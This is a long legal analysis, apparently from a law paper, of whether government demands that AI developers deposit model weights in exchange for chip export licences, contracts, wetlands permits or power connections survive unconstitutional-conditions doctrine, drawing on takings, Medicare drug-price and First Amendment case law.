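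This line is less clear than it looks from the raisin case. Monsanto, like the raisin growers, only wanted to sell something it had made. The Court treated pesticides differently because they are dangerous, but it did not explain how dangerous a product must be before permission to sell it becomes a special benefit. Frontier AI models fall somewhere between raisins and pesticides, because most customers use them for harmless office work, but the government worries about the few who might use them to break into computer networks.

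### Medicare's offer to the drug companies

Medicare insures people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Together they account for almost half of American spending on prescription drugs. For nearly two decades Congress barred Medicare officials from negotiating the prices of the drugs in its prescription plans. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials now choose some of the most expensive drugs without generic competitors each year and negotiate a "maximum fair price" for each. This price generally cannot exceed 75% of the average private price, and the limit is lower for older drugs.

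The first ten drugs included Eliquis, from Bristol Myers Squibb, and Xarelto, from Janssen. Both companies signed agreements to negotiate and later agreed to prices, while suing to have the programme declared unconstitutional. A month's supply of Xarelto had a list price of $517 in 2023, and the negotiated price is $197.

A company that stays in Medicare and Medicaid but does not agree to a price owes a tax on every sale of the chosen drug. Congress set the tax as a share of the price and the tax added together, starting at 65% and rising to 95% after 270 days. This makes the tax look smaller than it is. On a $100 sale, the tax starts at $185.71, which is 65% of the $285.71 total, and rises to $1,900.

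Janssen estimated that the tax it would owe on Xarelto would rise from more than $50 million a day to more than $600 million, and would probably total more than $90 billion in the first year. That is about as much as its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, sells worldwide in a year. The government did not dispute the figures. Congress's tax committee had predicted that a nearly identical tax in an earlier bill would raise no revenue, presumably because no company would choose to pay it.

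Under the Act, the tax stops if the company withdraws all its drugs, including those the government has not chosen, from Medicare's discount programme for prescription plans and from Medicaid's rebate programme. A company that leaves the Medicare discount programme on its own initiative must give 11 to 23 months' notice. Officials can end a company's participation in 30 days, but only if the company has knowingly broken the rules or there is "other good cause". In June 2023 they announced that they would treat any company's wish to avoid the negotiations as good cause.

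### Hardship and compulsion

On September 4, 2025, the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority accepted that refusing would be very expensive, but held that economic hardship is not legal compulsion. Nobody has to sell drugs to Medicare, and hospitals and doctors had been losing similar cases for decades because they could leave the programme. The majority added that manufacturers of some military hardware act voluntarily when they sell to the government, even though it is their only lawful customer.

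The companies could not rely on *Horne*. The raisin growers in that case could avoid the set-aside only by leaving the raisin business, whereas Janssen could leave Medicare and Medicaid and keep selling Xarelto to private buyers.

The companies also relied on *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). Congress had told the states to expand Medicaid or lose all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of a state's budget. The Supreme Court called this "economic dragooning" and held that it left the states no real option. The Third Circuit limited the ruling to states, which the Constitution protects as separate governments. It also feared that if *NFIB* covered private companies, the government could never renegotiate or end a contract.

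The fear that applying *NFIB* to companies would freeze every contract in place seems exaggerated. The Supreme Court objected particularly to threats against other, independent grants, and a court could apply that objection to companies by asking whether officials had used one programme as leverage in another. In the drug case, the Third Circuit answered this objection by saying that Medicare is a single stream of money and Congress had merely set conditions on part of it. That answer would work less well for a chip licence and a wetlands permit, which are separate programmes.

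Judge Hardiman dissented. He agreed with the majority that companies have no right to sell to the government and that falling profits do not make a choice involuntary, but he thought the 30-day exit did not legally exist. "Other good cause" comes straight after a reference to knowing violations, so he took it to mean similar misconduct. On his reading, officials had no authority to promise the 30-day exit, and a company had to give the full 11 to 23 months' notice.

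That would have made it impossible to leave before October 2, 2023, when the tax would have begun. To be out by then, the companies would have needed to give notice by January 29, 2022, months before Congress passed the Act. If they had given notice on August 29, 2023, the day officials announced the first ten drugs, they would have owed the tax for 15 months. Hardiman concluded that the companies had signed under threat of a ruinous penalty, which he read as covering their private sales as well. *Horne* had already established that the option of paying a penalty does not make a taking voluntary.

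The majority replied that "good cause" is a flexible phrase, and that a company's wish to escape a tax nobody could have foreseen qualifies. Hardiman's reading of the words is probably better, since it is odd for Congress to require at least 11 months' notice if any company can leave in 30 days by asking. But the majority's reading gave the companies a way out, and officials would have found it very hard to tax a company that had relied on their written promise. Still, a company that learned on August 29 that its drug was on the list had only until about September 2 to give 30 days' notice.

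The two opinions are closer than their conclusions suggest. The majority held that the companies could have avoided the 1,900% tax. It did not hold that a company acts voluntarily when it cannot avoid such a tax. Hardiman, in turn, would not have ruled for a company whose only complaint was that the government was too big a customer to lose.

### The other appeals

The Second Circuit (2025), which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, had reached the same result a month earlier in a case about the diabetes drug Jardiance. Its maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, estimated that leaving Medicare and Medicaid would cost it more than half its US net sales. The judges held that a company choosing between bad options still has a choice, even if it signs under protest, as Boehringer did. Courts have therefore found coercion where a state risked losing a tenth of its budget, but not where a company risked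 losing more than half its US sales.

Two parts of the opinion could help a developer. The judges stressed that Medicare was acting as a buyer, and that the Constitution treats the government differently when it acts as a lawmaker by regulating or licensing. They would also assess tools that no private buyer has, such as fines, separately from the government's purchasing. An agency that grants export licences or wetlands permits buys nothing, so it cannot simply rely on Medicare's defence.

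The Second Circuit also treated voluntariness and unconstitutional conditions as separate questions. Because Boehringer had joined the programme voluntarily, the government had not taken its drugs outright. But the judges still considered whether the terms were unconstitutional conditions, since that doctrine protects even people who were free to decline. They upheld the terms because the price limits served Medicare's purpose of controlling costs and applied only to sales within Medicare. A developer that had freely agreed to deposit its model weights could therefore still argue that the demand went beyond the programme it had joined.

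Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government can avoid constitutional review of a programme by using economic pressure to make companies join. In April, the Trump administration defended the drug price negotiation law, which President Biden had signed, by telling the justices that companies can choose not to take part (Payne, 2026, *US Again Urges High Court To Back Drug Price Program*). On May 18, 2026, the Court declined without comment to hear appeals by six drug companies (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law*).

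A refusal to hear a case leaves the appeals courts' rulings in force in their own regions without deciding whether they were right. Neither ruling binds the judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. But drug companies had by then lost at least eighteen decisions, according to Bullock (2026) in *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat*. Bullock thinks the coercion theory has probably reached a dead end. The newer lawsuits are based instead on the claim that officials have misread the statute.

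### What the developer could refuse

Under this case law, only some of the exchanges in the running example count as voluntary, and the amount of money at stake explains little of the difference.

| What officials would withhold | What the developer loses | Is the exchange voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| The $200 million contract | $80 million, or 13% of the model's expected earnings | Yes. It can sell to everyone else |
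| The licence for 50,000 chips | Its planned capacity abroad | Unsettled. The government is regulating, but the developer can still sell its model |
| The wetlands permit, on its own land | The use of that land for a data center | Probably not. Building there is an ordinary use of property |
| The grid connection | Power for the new site | Depends on whether the law already entitled it to a connection |

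The contract is an easy case for the government under either of the Third Circuit's opinions. The developer stands to lose a much smaller share of its business than Boehringer did, and it faces no penalty for declining.

Now suppose an official repeats the Pentagon's earlier threat about export controls, saying that if the developer turns down the contract, the Commerce Department will require licences for its foreign sales and refuse to grant them. If foreign customers account for $200 million of the model's expected earnings, turning down the contract now costs the developer $280 million, most of it from private buyers. This is the situation that Hardiman described. The majority's reasoning would not clearly support the arrangement either, because it relied on the companies being able to leave without losing their private sales, and this developer would lose private sales for turning down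 the contract.

### Ordinary business or special benefit

The argument for treating exports as a special benefit is fairly strong. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The government has long required licences for exports with military uses. *Horne* concerned sales between American states, and the Court did not suggest that raisin growers had the same right to sell abroad.

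A developer could reply that most of its foreign business does not look like arms dealing. A customer in Paris who pays for answers from a model running in Virginia is buying an ordinary service, and in *Nollan* the Court refused to treat an activity as a benefit merely because it needs a permit. This argument is stronger for models than for chips. Advanced chips are physical goods that the government already licenses because of what they could do in a rival's hands, so a court would probably treat them more like pesticides than raisins. For sales of a model, much would depend on how dangerous it is, since a model that can break into computer systems is easier to compare to a pesticide than one that drafts letters.

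Developers have their strongest case when the government puts conditions on selling a model to Americans. If it required them to deposit the weights before any domestic sale, they could avoid the requirement only by leaving the business, like the raisin growers. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes close to this, because a developer that refused to comply would have to keep its system off the market. To defend such a requirement, the government would have to argue that frontier models are so hazardous that selling them is a privilege, and it would have trouble explaining why its own agencies are so keen to use them.

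For data centers, whether the exchange is voluntary depends on who owns the land. If the developer owns the site, *Nollan* applies, and the wetlands permit restricts something the owner may otherwise do. The government might argue that the developer could build on drier land elsewhere. That is more reasonable than telling raisin growers to make wine, but it has the same flaw, because the owner would have to give up an ordinary use of its own property. If the developer wants to build on federal land, it is asking to use the government's property, and a landlord may usually set conditions on its use.

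Electric power is harder to classify. Utilities generally have to serve customers in their area without unfair discrimination, so a data center that meets the usual terms can argue that it was entitled to a connection, though not that it was entitled to be connected ahead of others.

### Refusing every benefit at once

If the developer refused to deposit its weights and officials withheld the chip licence, the contract, the permit and the power connection, it could still use its existing servers to earn the $520 million it expects from non-government customers. That is probably enough to make its choice voluntary under the Third Circuit's reasoning.

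The developer would be in trouble within a year or two, however, because its current model would be out of date and it might not have the chips or the site to train a competitive successor. Drug companies can wait longer, because a successful drug can keep selling for years. A court that looked only at current sales would miss most of what the developer stood to lose. But this is still an argument about economic hardship, and courts have been rejecting such arguments from hospitals and drug companies for decades.

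The developer would do better to object to the agencies' combined refusals. Each agency has its own statute and its own grounds for refusing, and the Army Corps' grounds concern water, not AI. If they all refuse on the same day because the developer will not hand over the same weights, that would suggest punishment under Berman's test, and the case begins to resemble the threat to independent grants in *NFIB*. Huberfeld and Lawrence propose that courts look harder at conditions that the executive branch combines across separate statutory programmes. They limit the proposal to spending conditions that affect speech and leave other kinds of regulatory condition to later work, so a developer with a property claim over a permit would be asking a court to extend it. They also accept that close review could interfere with ordinary programmes.

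Cloud companies might make the problem less serious. A developer that cannot build its own data center can rent computing power from a company that already has land, chips and electricity, so it would still have that option if the government withheld permits only from the developer. If officials also refused permits to any cloud company that served it, the developer would have nowhere to train its next model. Telling it to rely on its existing servers would then resemble the government's argument in Horne, which the Supreme Court rejected, that raisin growers could sell their grapes for wine instead.

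## Whether the demand is related to the benefit

Even a developer that freely agreed to deposit its weights could challenge the condition on the ground that it has too little to do with the benefit. How hard that is to prove depends on how close a connection the courts require. The general requirement, germaneness, is only that the condition be related to the benefit's purpose. Officials can meet it fairly easily if they can define that purpose as broadly as they like, since chips, software contracts and data centers all have something to do with national security.

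The Supreme Court has developed a stricter test for land-use permits. The condition must serve the same interest that would justify refusing the permit, a requirement the Court calls an essential nexus. It must also be roughly proportional, in kind and size, to the harm the project would cause. Dorf on Law's *Distinguishing Taxes from Takings* (2013) describes the test as an exception to judges' usual deference to the government in takings cases. A developer would like courts to apply the test to export licences and contracts too, but it is unclear whether they would.

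### The beach house and the word "access"

The Nollans wanted to replace a run-down bungalow on the California coast with a three-bedroom house. The California Coastal Commission would allow this only if they let the public walk along the strip of beach between their seawall and the high-tide line. There were public beaches a quarter of a mile to the north and about 1,800 feet to the south. The commission reasoned that a bigger house would hide the ocean from people on the road, who might not realise there was a beach they could use.

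In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled for the Nollans by five votes to four. It assumed that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view. If so, the commission could also have limited the height of the house, or even made the Nollans provide a spot on their land from which passers-by could look at the sea. But a right to walk along the beach does not help drivers see it from the road. Justice Scalia wrote that the commission's defence depended on a play on the word "access", which it used to mean both seeing the beach and walking on it. Justia's *Property Rights & Land Use Supreme Court Cases* gives the rule that a permit condition has to serve the same purpose as the ban on building.

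Scalia compared the condition to a law against shouting fire in a crowded theatre that exempted anyone who paid $100 to the state treasury. The ban alone would be valid, and $100 is not much money, but the payment is unrelated to the reason for the ban.

Officials who want model weights could play on the word "security" in the same way. The Commerce Department may fear that chips sent abroad will reach a rival army, while the Pentagon may want a model that nobody can switch off. Both are security concerns, but giving the Pentagon a copy of the weights would not stop anyone from diverting a shipment of chips.

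### The hardware store and the cycle path

Florence Dolan owned a plumbing and electrical supply store beside a creek in Tigard, Oregon. She wanted to expand the store from 9,700 to 17,600 square feet and pave a 39-space car park. The city agreed on condition that she give it the part of her land in the creek's floodplain, plus a 15-foot strip next to it for a pedestrian and cycle path. Together these were about a tenth of her 1.67-acre property.

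Both conditions had the essential nexus that *Nollan* requires. More paving sends more rainwater into the creek, and a bigger store brings more car trips, some of which a cycle path might replace. But in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) the Court, again divided five to four, held that the city had not justified the size of either demand. The city could have prevented flooding by keeping the floodplain free of buildings, and it never explained why it also had to own the land and let the public in. It estimated that the larger store would generate 435 more car trips a day, but found only that the path "could" offset some of them, while the Court required a finding that it would, or was at least likely to.

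Under *Dolan*, the government bears the burden of justifying the demand. It must look at the particular project and make some effort to quantify its findings, though it does not have to calculate exactly. An agency that asked for model weights because they "could" be useful in a crisis would not meet this standard.

The government also does not have to choose the least demanding condition that would work. But the floodplain ruling shows that if a much smaller demand would plainly deal with the harm, officials will struggle to justify asking for more. A developer could make this argument whenever officials want a usable copy of a model to answer a question they could answer by testing it on the developer's servers.

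### Coy Koontz's wetlands

Coy Koontz Sr. bought 14.9 acres of undeveloped land east of Orlando, Florida, in 1972, and in 1994 he applied to build on 3.7 acres of it. Much of the property was wetland, and the St. Johns River Water Management District required anyone who built on wetlands to offset the damage elsewhere. Koontz offered the district a conservation easement on the remaining 11 acres or so, which would have barred building on nearly three-quarters of his land.

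The District thought this was too little and suggested two ways to get a permit. Koontz could build on a single acre and put the other 13.9 under an easement. Or he could build on all 3.7 acres and give the easement he had offered, if he also paid contractors to replace culverts or fill in ditches on land the District owned several miles away. That work would have improved about 50 acres of wetland. The District said it would also consider anything equivalent. Koontz refused to improve his first offer, and the District refused the permits.

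A Florida judge heard experts for two days and ruled for Koontz, finding that nearby construction had already "seriously degraded" the northern section. The Florida Supreme Court reversed for two reasons. The District had refused the permit rather than granting it with conditions, so it had never acquired anything from Koontz, and it had asked him to spend money rather than give up land.

### A refusal that takes nothing

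All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected the first of these reasons. If the test applied only to permits that had been granted, officials could avoid it by writing that a permit is "denied until" the owner hands over property, instead of "approved if" the owner does so. An agency that refuses a permit because an owner insists on the right to compensation has burdened that right, even though the owner still has the property. This is true even if the agency could have refused the permit for some other reason and asked for nothing.

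A developer that keeps its weights and loses its permit can therefore sue without first handing over a copy. Handing one over would defeat the purpose of suing.

An owner who refuses the demand and is denied the benefit can recover money only if the law under which it sues allows it. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation only for a taking, and in this case the government has taken nothing. Koontz relied on a Florida statute, and the Court declined to say what remedies might exist in other cases. Justice Kagan thought the statute clearly did not entitle him to money, because it covered only takings. A Florida appeals court still reaffirmed his award in 2014.

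An AI developer in a dispute with a federal agency has no such state law to rely on. It can ask a court to strike out the condition, but it may get no compensation for the time it loses. Koontz applied in 1994 and won in the Supreme Court 19 years later, in 2013, and the model in the running example would be obsolete long before a case like that ended.

The Court added that an agency has not imposed an unconstitutional condition if it offers at least one alternative that passes the test, whatever else it offered. An agency that asked for either a copy of the weights or an independent audit of the foreign data center's security would probably be safe, provided the audit was a real option.

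The government must still justify a condition on a benefit even if it offers a smaller benefit without that condition. In *Koontz*, the District pointed out that Koontz could have built on one acre without paying for work elsewhere. But he had applied to build on 3.7 acres, and the Court asked what he had to do to get the other 2.7. If Commerce offered the developer 13,500 chips with no deposit and the full 50,000 with one, a court following *Koontz* would ask whether the deposit was a proper condition for the remaining 36,500.

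### Money, and Justice Kagan's dissent

The justices held, five to four, that the test covers demands for money. Justice Alito, for the majority, worried that officials would otherwise let each applicant choose between giving up an easement and paying its value. Because officials need to offer only one lawful option, adding the payment option would prevent courts from reviewing the demand for land.

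Kagan replied that the test exists to stop the government from using a permit to obtain what it would otherwise have to pay for. In her view, an order to spend money on public wetlands is not a taking because it does not affect any identified piece of property, so making it a permit condition does not require anyone to give up a constitutional right. She predicted that ordinary local charges would lead to constitutional disputes and that judges would find it very hard to tell a fee from a tax.

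Kagan probably had the stronger argument logically, but a developer defending its weights does not need to refute it. Weights are specific, identifiable property, so if an outright order to hand over a copy would be a taking, a demand for the copy in return for a land-use permit is subject to the test under Kagan's reasoning as well as Alito's. The majority's rule on money helps the developer only if officials offer a way to pay instead. Under that rule, an agency could not avoid the test by offering to accept $9 million, the expected cost of a sealed copy in the running example, in place of the copy.

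Kagan also denied that the District had demanded anything. It had made suggestions, invited other suggestions, and asked Koontz at the final hearing whether he would keep negotiating. She feared that if every suggestion could lead to a lawsuit, a sensible government lawyer would tell officials to refuse applications without discussing them. The majority did not decide how specific a demand must be.

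The test in *Koontz* applies to demands, and an agency that refuses a permit without making one faces only the much weaker *Penn Central* test. An official who let a developer know informally that handing over its weights would help its application, and put nothing in writing, would leave the developer very little to challenge.

### Conditions that a legislature sets

Courts disagreed for decades about whether the test applied to conditions set by legislation (Hodges and La Fetra, *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, 2025). Hodges worked on the landowners' side in both the *Koontz* and *Sheetz* cases. Under the narrower view, the danger came from officials bargaining with one applicant at a time, and it did not arise when a legislature set the same terms for everybody. California's courts took that view. They limited the test to fees that an agency imposed on an individual applicant at its discretion,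 according to the law firm Manatt's *Even Under the Nollan/Dolan Test, the Court of Appeal Holds Development Fees*.

George Sheetz wanted to put a 1,854-square-foot manufactured home on his land in El Dorado County, California. The county charged him $23,420 under its schedule of fees for the traffic that new buildings create. He paid, then objected that the county had never shown that one modest house would cause that much traffic, according to Inverse Condemnation, a property-law blog.

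In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the test applies to legislatures too. According to the case archive Oyez's summary of the opinion, the Takings Clause binds every branch of government equally. Congress therefore could not avoid the test by requiring developers to deposit weights under a permit statute instead of leaving the demand to an agency.

The Court did not decide whether the county's fee was lawful, or whether a condition that covers a whole class of properties must fit each one as closely as a condition aimed at a single project. On July 29, 2025, the California Court of Appeal applied the test Sheetz had argued for and upheld the $23,420 fee, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Sheetz Loses Again*. Another firm's summary, BBK's *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz* (2025), concludes that fees for a whole class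 of developments can pass the test.

A law requiring the owner of every large data centre to deposit its model weights would be harder for Congress to defend than a traffic fee is for a county. A county can charge more for a shopping centre than for a house, but this law would demand the same thing from a site with slight effects as from one with severe effects, because part of a model's weights is useless without the rest.

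### Whether the test reaches beyond land

The wetlands permit in the running example is a land-use permit, so the strict test should apply to it, although the Supreme Court has never considered an agency's demand for anything like model weights. It is harder to say whether the test applies to export licences and federal contracts, a question the drug companies raised in their challenge to Medicare's price negotiations.

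In the Third Circuit's *Janssen Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Sec'y of HHS* (2025), the majority declined to extend the test. It noted that in more than thirty years the Supreme Court had applied the test only to land-use permits, and that *Koontz* had justified it by two features of the permit process. First, a permit is often worth far more than the property officials want, so applicants are easy to extort. Second, many building projects impose costs on the public that a gift of land can offset, so officials sometimes have a good reason to ask for one. The majority thought neither feature was relevant to a contract to supply Medicare.

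Bristol Myers Squibb's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* called this limit "cramped". The company was arguing its own case, but the objection has some force. After *Horne*, the government must pay for raisins it seizes just as it must pay for land, so it is odd to protect only land from extortion. An official who holds up a chip licence until a developer gives in has the same sort of power as one who holds up a building permit, and perhaps more, because a licence for 50,000 chips may be worth more than most buildings.

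A better argument for extending the test comes from *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on union organisers. The Court said its ruling would not turn every safety inspection into a taking. It explained that the government may require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, and that such conditions should easily satisfy nexus and rough proportionality. Its examples included inspections of pesticide makers, drug factories and nuclear materials. This passage was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts. But in it the Court assumed that the two-part test covers licences unrelated to land use, and the Third Circuit did not address the passage when it discussed the test.

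*Monsanto* is the developer's main obstacle. The company was giving up trade secrets, yet the Court required only a rational relation to a legitimate government interest, which is a very easy standard to meet. *Nollan* set a stricter test three years later, and *Cedar Point* cited *Monsanto* as an example of an inspection regime that would pass it, so the Court may no longer see the two standards as separate. But it has never said that the stricter test replaced the other for trade secrets.

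*The Costs of Koontz* (2015) also raises a practical objection, that the test lets judges override elected representatives and the technical staff of planning agencies. The objection would be stronger if a judge had to decide how much a shipment of chips might help a foreign army and how far a particular safeguard would reduce the danger, because most judges know less about these questions than about traffic.

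On balance, the case for extending the test to export licences is better than the Third Circuit's opinion suggests, because both features it identified are present. Officials have broad discretion over a licence that can be worth far more than what they ask for, and the exports may create dangers that a well-chosen condition would reduce. Both points apply less to contracts, because the government is a customer, and a company that sells it software does not create a public harm that the company then has to offset.

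Owners could still lose if courts extended *Nollan* and *Dolan*. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, applied both cases to the raisin programme, found that the demand for raisins was related and proportionate to the aim of stabilising the market, and ruled for the government. The Supreme Court reversed the next year because it regarded the programme as an outright physical taking.

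### What the demand should be proportional to

The Third Circuit added in a footnote that the drug-price programme would pass even if the companies' proposed version of the test applied. Under that version, a condition that takes property must have a nexus to the government programme and be proportional to the benefit. Lower prices serve Medicare's aim of making drugs affordable, and in return for smaller profits on a few drugs, each company can collect Medicare payments on many others.

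The footnote seems reasonable for a purchase, but it reverses the logic of *Dolan*. The city of Tigard had to compare its demand with the traffic and flooding a bigger store would cause, not with the money Dolan would make from it. If proportionality depends on the value of the benefit, the government may ask for more when the applicant needs the permit more, which is the danger the Court described in *Koontz*.

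Suppose a wetlands permit for a new data center is worth $300 million to the developer, and the Army Corps of Engineers demands a sealed copy of the model weights in return, at an expected cost to the developer of $9 million. The demand looks modest next to the benefit, since it is only 3% of the permit's value. But it is not proportional to the harm to the wetland, because holding the weights would not replace any of the lost flood control or bird habitat. A developer would be wise to avoid the drug companies' wording.

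If the strict test does not apply, a court could still ask, as the Second Circuit did about the drug prices, whether a condition serves the programme's purpose and stays within the programme. Courts distinguish similarly between conditions inside and outside a programme in free speech cases. For property, this standard is looser than *Dolan* because it does not require the government to measure any harm. It would still prevent an agency from using one programme to obtain something that belongs to another programme.

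### Four demands

A court applying the land-use test outside land use would have to identify the harm that the benefit might cause, then ask whether the demand reduces that harm and whether a smaller demand would be enough.

| Benefit and demand | Harm the benefit could cause | Does the demand reduce it? | Would less do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence, for proof that weights abroad are secure | Theft of the chips' computing power or of the weights stored with them | Yes | Probably not much less |
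| Chip licence, for a usable copy | The same | Hardly | Yes: inspections, audits or testing |
| Wetlands permit, for a sealed copy | Loss of wetland | No | The agency could require new wetland instead |
| Contract, for a copy of the model the agency is buying | None that needs offsetting | The question does not fit | A buyer need not settle for less |

If the developer wants to run its model on 50,000 chips in a foreign data center, thieves or a hostile government might copy the weights or use the chips themselves. Officials could ask for proof of security, such as an outside audit, a list of everyone able to copy the files, and a right to inspect the building. These conditions address the reason for controlling the export, and officials can adjust them to the size of the shipment, since 500 chips need less security. The developer also keeps the only copies of its weights, so it would have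 trouble showing that it had given up any property. It might have a complaint if officials insisted on inspecting US servers unrelated to the export.

**A usable copy for the same licence.** The government can make a respectable argument that this demand is related to the export. If foreign spies stole the weights, they could use the model against American computer systems, and officials who already had a copy could study it and prepare defences. But this argument supports a copy for testing at most, and access to the developer's own servers would often be enough. It does not justify a copy for logistics or intelligence work, because those uses do not address the risk of theft.

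Spies could steal the second copy too, so the deposit may increase the danger that justifies the licence requirement. A usable copy would cost the developer about $96 million whether it exported 50,000 chips or 500, so the demand bears no relation to the size of the risk. The demand would probably fail the land-use test, but it might well survive under *Monsanto*, because a court could easily find a rational connection between controlling powerful chips and understanding powerful models.

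Suppose the new site would destroy ten acres of wetland, and the agency demands a sealed copy of the weights in return for a permit. The agency could reasonably require the developer to restore a similar area nearby, or somewhat more in case the restoration goes badly. But a sealed copy of the weights restores no wetland, so the developer wins at the first step. The small burden of handing over a sealed copy does not save the demand, just as the small size of the $100 payment does not in Scalia's example.

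The government might reply that the real harm comes from the powerful models the data center will help to train, and that a sealed copy would protect the public if the developer collapsed or refused to keep serving the military. But the developer could train the same models on dry land without a wetlands permit, so filling in the wetland does not add to the danger. The agency would also need legal authority to refuse a wetlands permit because of what the applicant's computers will be used for. The Florida law in *Koontz* allowed conditions to protect the district's water, and a court would be unlikely to read a law of that kind as allowing a demand for model weights.

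**A copy of the model the agency is buying.** The land-use test assumes that the applicant wants permission to do something that might hurt other people. A developer selling software to an agency is not asking for such permission, so there is no harm to measure the demand against. The government easily meets the looser standard, because the copy is part of what it is paying for. The agency does not have to prove that a subscription would have been inadequate.

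The agency's case would be weaker if it asked for weights that have little to do with the purchase. Suppose the $200 million contract covers one model for office work, but the agency also wants a copy of an unreleased model that can break into computer networks. Bristol Myers Squibb made a similar complaint about Medicare, arguing that Congress used all of a company's other drugs as leverage to obtain a low price for one. The company also warned that officials can always redefine a programme to include whatever they are asking for. An agency could describe its $200 million purchase as part of a "national AI capability programme" and claim that every model the developer owns falls within it. A court could guard against this by checking which model the agency needs for the work described in the contract.

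## Conditions that burden speech or privacy

The government can satisfy the Fifth Amendment by paying for the property it takes, so a property claim may not keep a developer's weights secret. Payment does not make it lawful to violate freedom of speech, which the First Amendment protects, or to carry out an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits. A developer with a good claim under either of those amendments could therefore ask a court to stop the demand, whatever compensation officials offered.

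The speech claim is mostly weak, because giving files privately to an agency does not make a developer say anything. The privacy claim is stronger, especially when officials want a copy to examine.

### The pledge against prostitution

In 2003 Congress set two conditions on funding for private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. The groups could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups that had no wish to promote prostitution objected to the second condition. They feared that adopting the policy would offend some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes, and force them to censor their privately funded discussions.

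The Supreme Court struck down the anti-prostitution pledge by six votes to two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may specify which activities it wants to pay for, and that a group that dislikes a funding condition must normally turn down the money. But Congress may not use the money to control speech outside the programme. A separate condition already barred groups from using federal funds to promote prostitution. The pledge went further and restricted what they could say outside the programme, because a group cannot profess a belief while spending a grant and then contradict it "on its own time and dime".

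Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since officials can describe almost any condition as part of a programme. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that the pledge only helped the government choose suitable partners and that a condition need only be relevant to the programme. Even he said this test would not let the government exclude bidders for defence contracts for refusing to denounce prostitution.

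A developer could rely on this decision if an agency made it say publicly that military uses of AI are safe, or forbade it to criticise the agency. Anthropic's claim that officials retaliated against its public criticism also concerns this kind of speech. A demand for a copy of the weights does not, by itself, limit what the developer can say.

### Clinics and military recruiters

The Supreme Court had upheld a narrower condition in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). It applied only to projects funded by federal family-planning grants. Within those projects, clinics could not counsel patients about abortion as a method of family planning, or advocate it. They could still do both in separate programmes funded with other money.

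For AI, *Rust* is more useful in disputes over how a model behaves than over who holds it. An agency that specifies how a model should answer the agency's staff is defining what it is buying. If it also dictated how the model answered everyone else, the condition would begin to resemble the pledge.

In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), known as *FAIR*, law schools had restricted military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. Congress required universities to give the military the same access as other employers or lose money from several federal departments. The Court unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that Congress could have directly required universities to provide that access. It held that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. Schools might have to send emails announcing the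 time and place of a recruiter's visit, but the Court considered this incidental to letting the recruiter in.

*FAIR* is a serious obstacle to a speech claim over weights, because handing over files looks much more like letting a military recruiter onto campus than like reciting a pledge. The Court also deferred heavily to Congress because the law concerned raising armies, and a defence agency would surely ask for similar deference. But an official who demands weights without statutory authority is in a weaker position than Congress was.

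### How the Third Circuit used the three cases

The drug companies that challenged Medicare's price negotiations also made a speech claim. Their contracts with the government said that they "agreed" to "negotiate" a "maximum fair price", and the companies argued that the wording implied they had joined freely and that their earlier prices were unfair.

The Third Circuit rejected the claim in 2025, relying on *FAIR*, *Rust* and the pledge case. It followed *FAIR* in treating the contracts' wording as incidental to setting a price, which is conduct. It also cited *FAIR* for the point that a company is not compelled to speak if it can decline the money. It then applied the test from the pledge case and found that the disputed words were confined to the programme. Like the clinics in *Rust*, the companies could say what they liked elsewhere, including that the negotiations were a sham.

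Judge Hardiman objected in dissent that Congress could simply have set a price but instead made the companies sign statements they had rejected from the start. He has a point, since "maximum fair price" is a political slogan as well as a defined term. But his argument depends on the message in those statements, and a file of model weights contains no message about whether its owner is willing to hand it over.

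### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s, courts first had to decide whether computer code is speech, after the government restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding.

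In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code without a licence, but required one for the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

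*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable programming languages and discuss them with colleagues, whereas nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The paper compares weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and the *Bernstein* panel did not extend its ruling to object code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) similarly treats weights as mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revised version of the first paper, claims more cautiously that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree, but that this does not rule out regulation.

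A court should not deny weights protection just because people cannot read them. Nobody can read the data on a film disc either, but a ban on the disc would plainly restrict speech. Mark and Scher acknowledge a better argument for protecting weights, which is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court cannot neatly separate what the model does from what it expresses.

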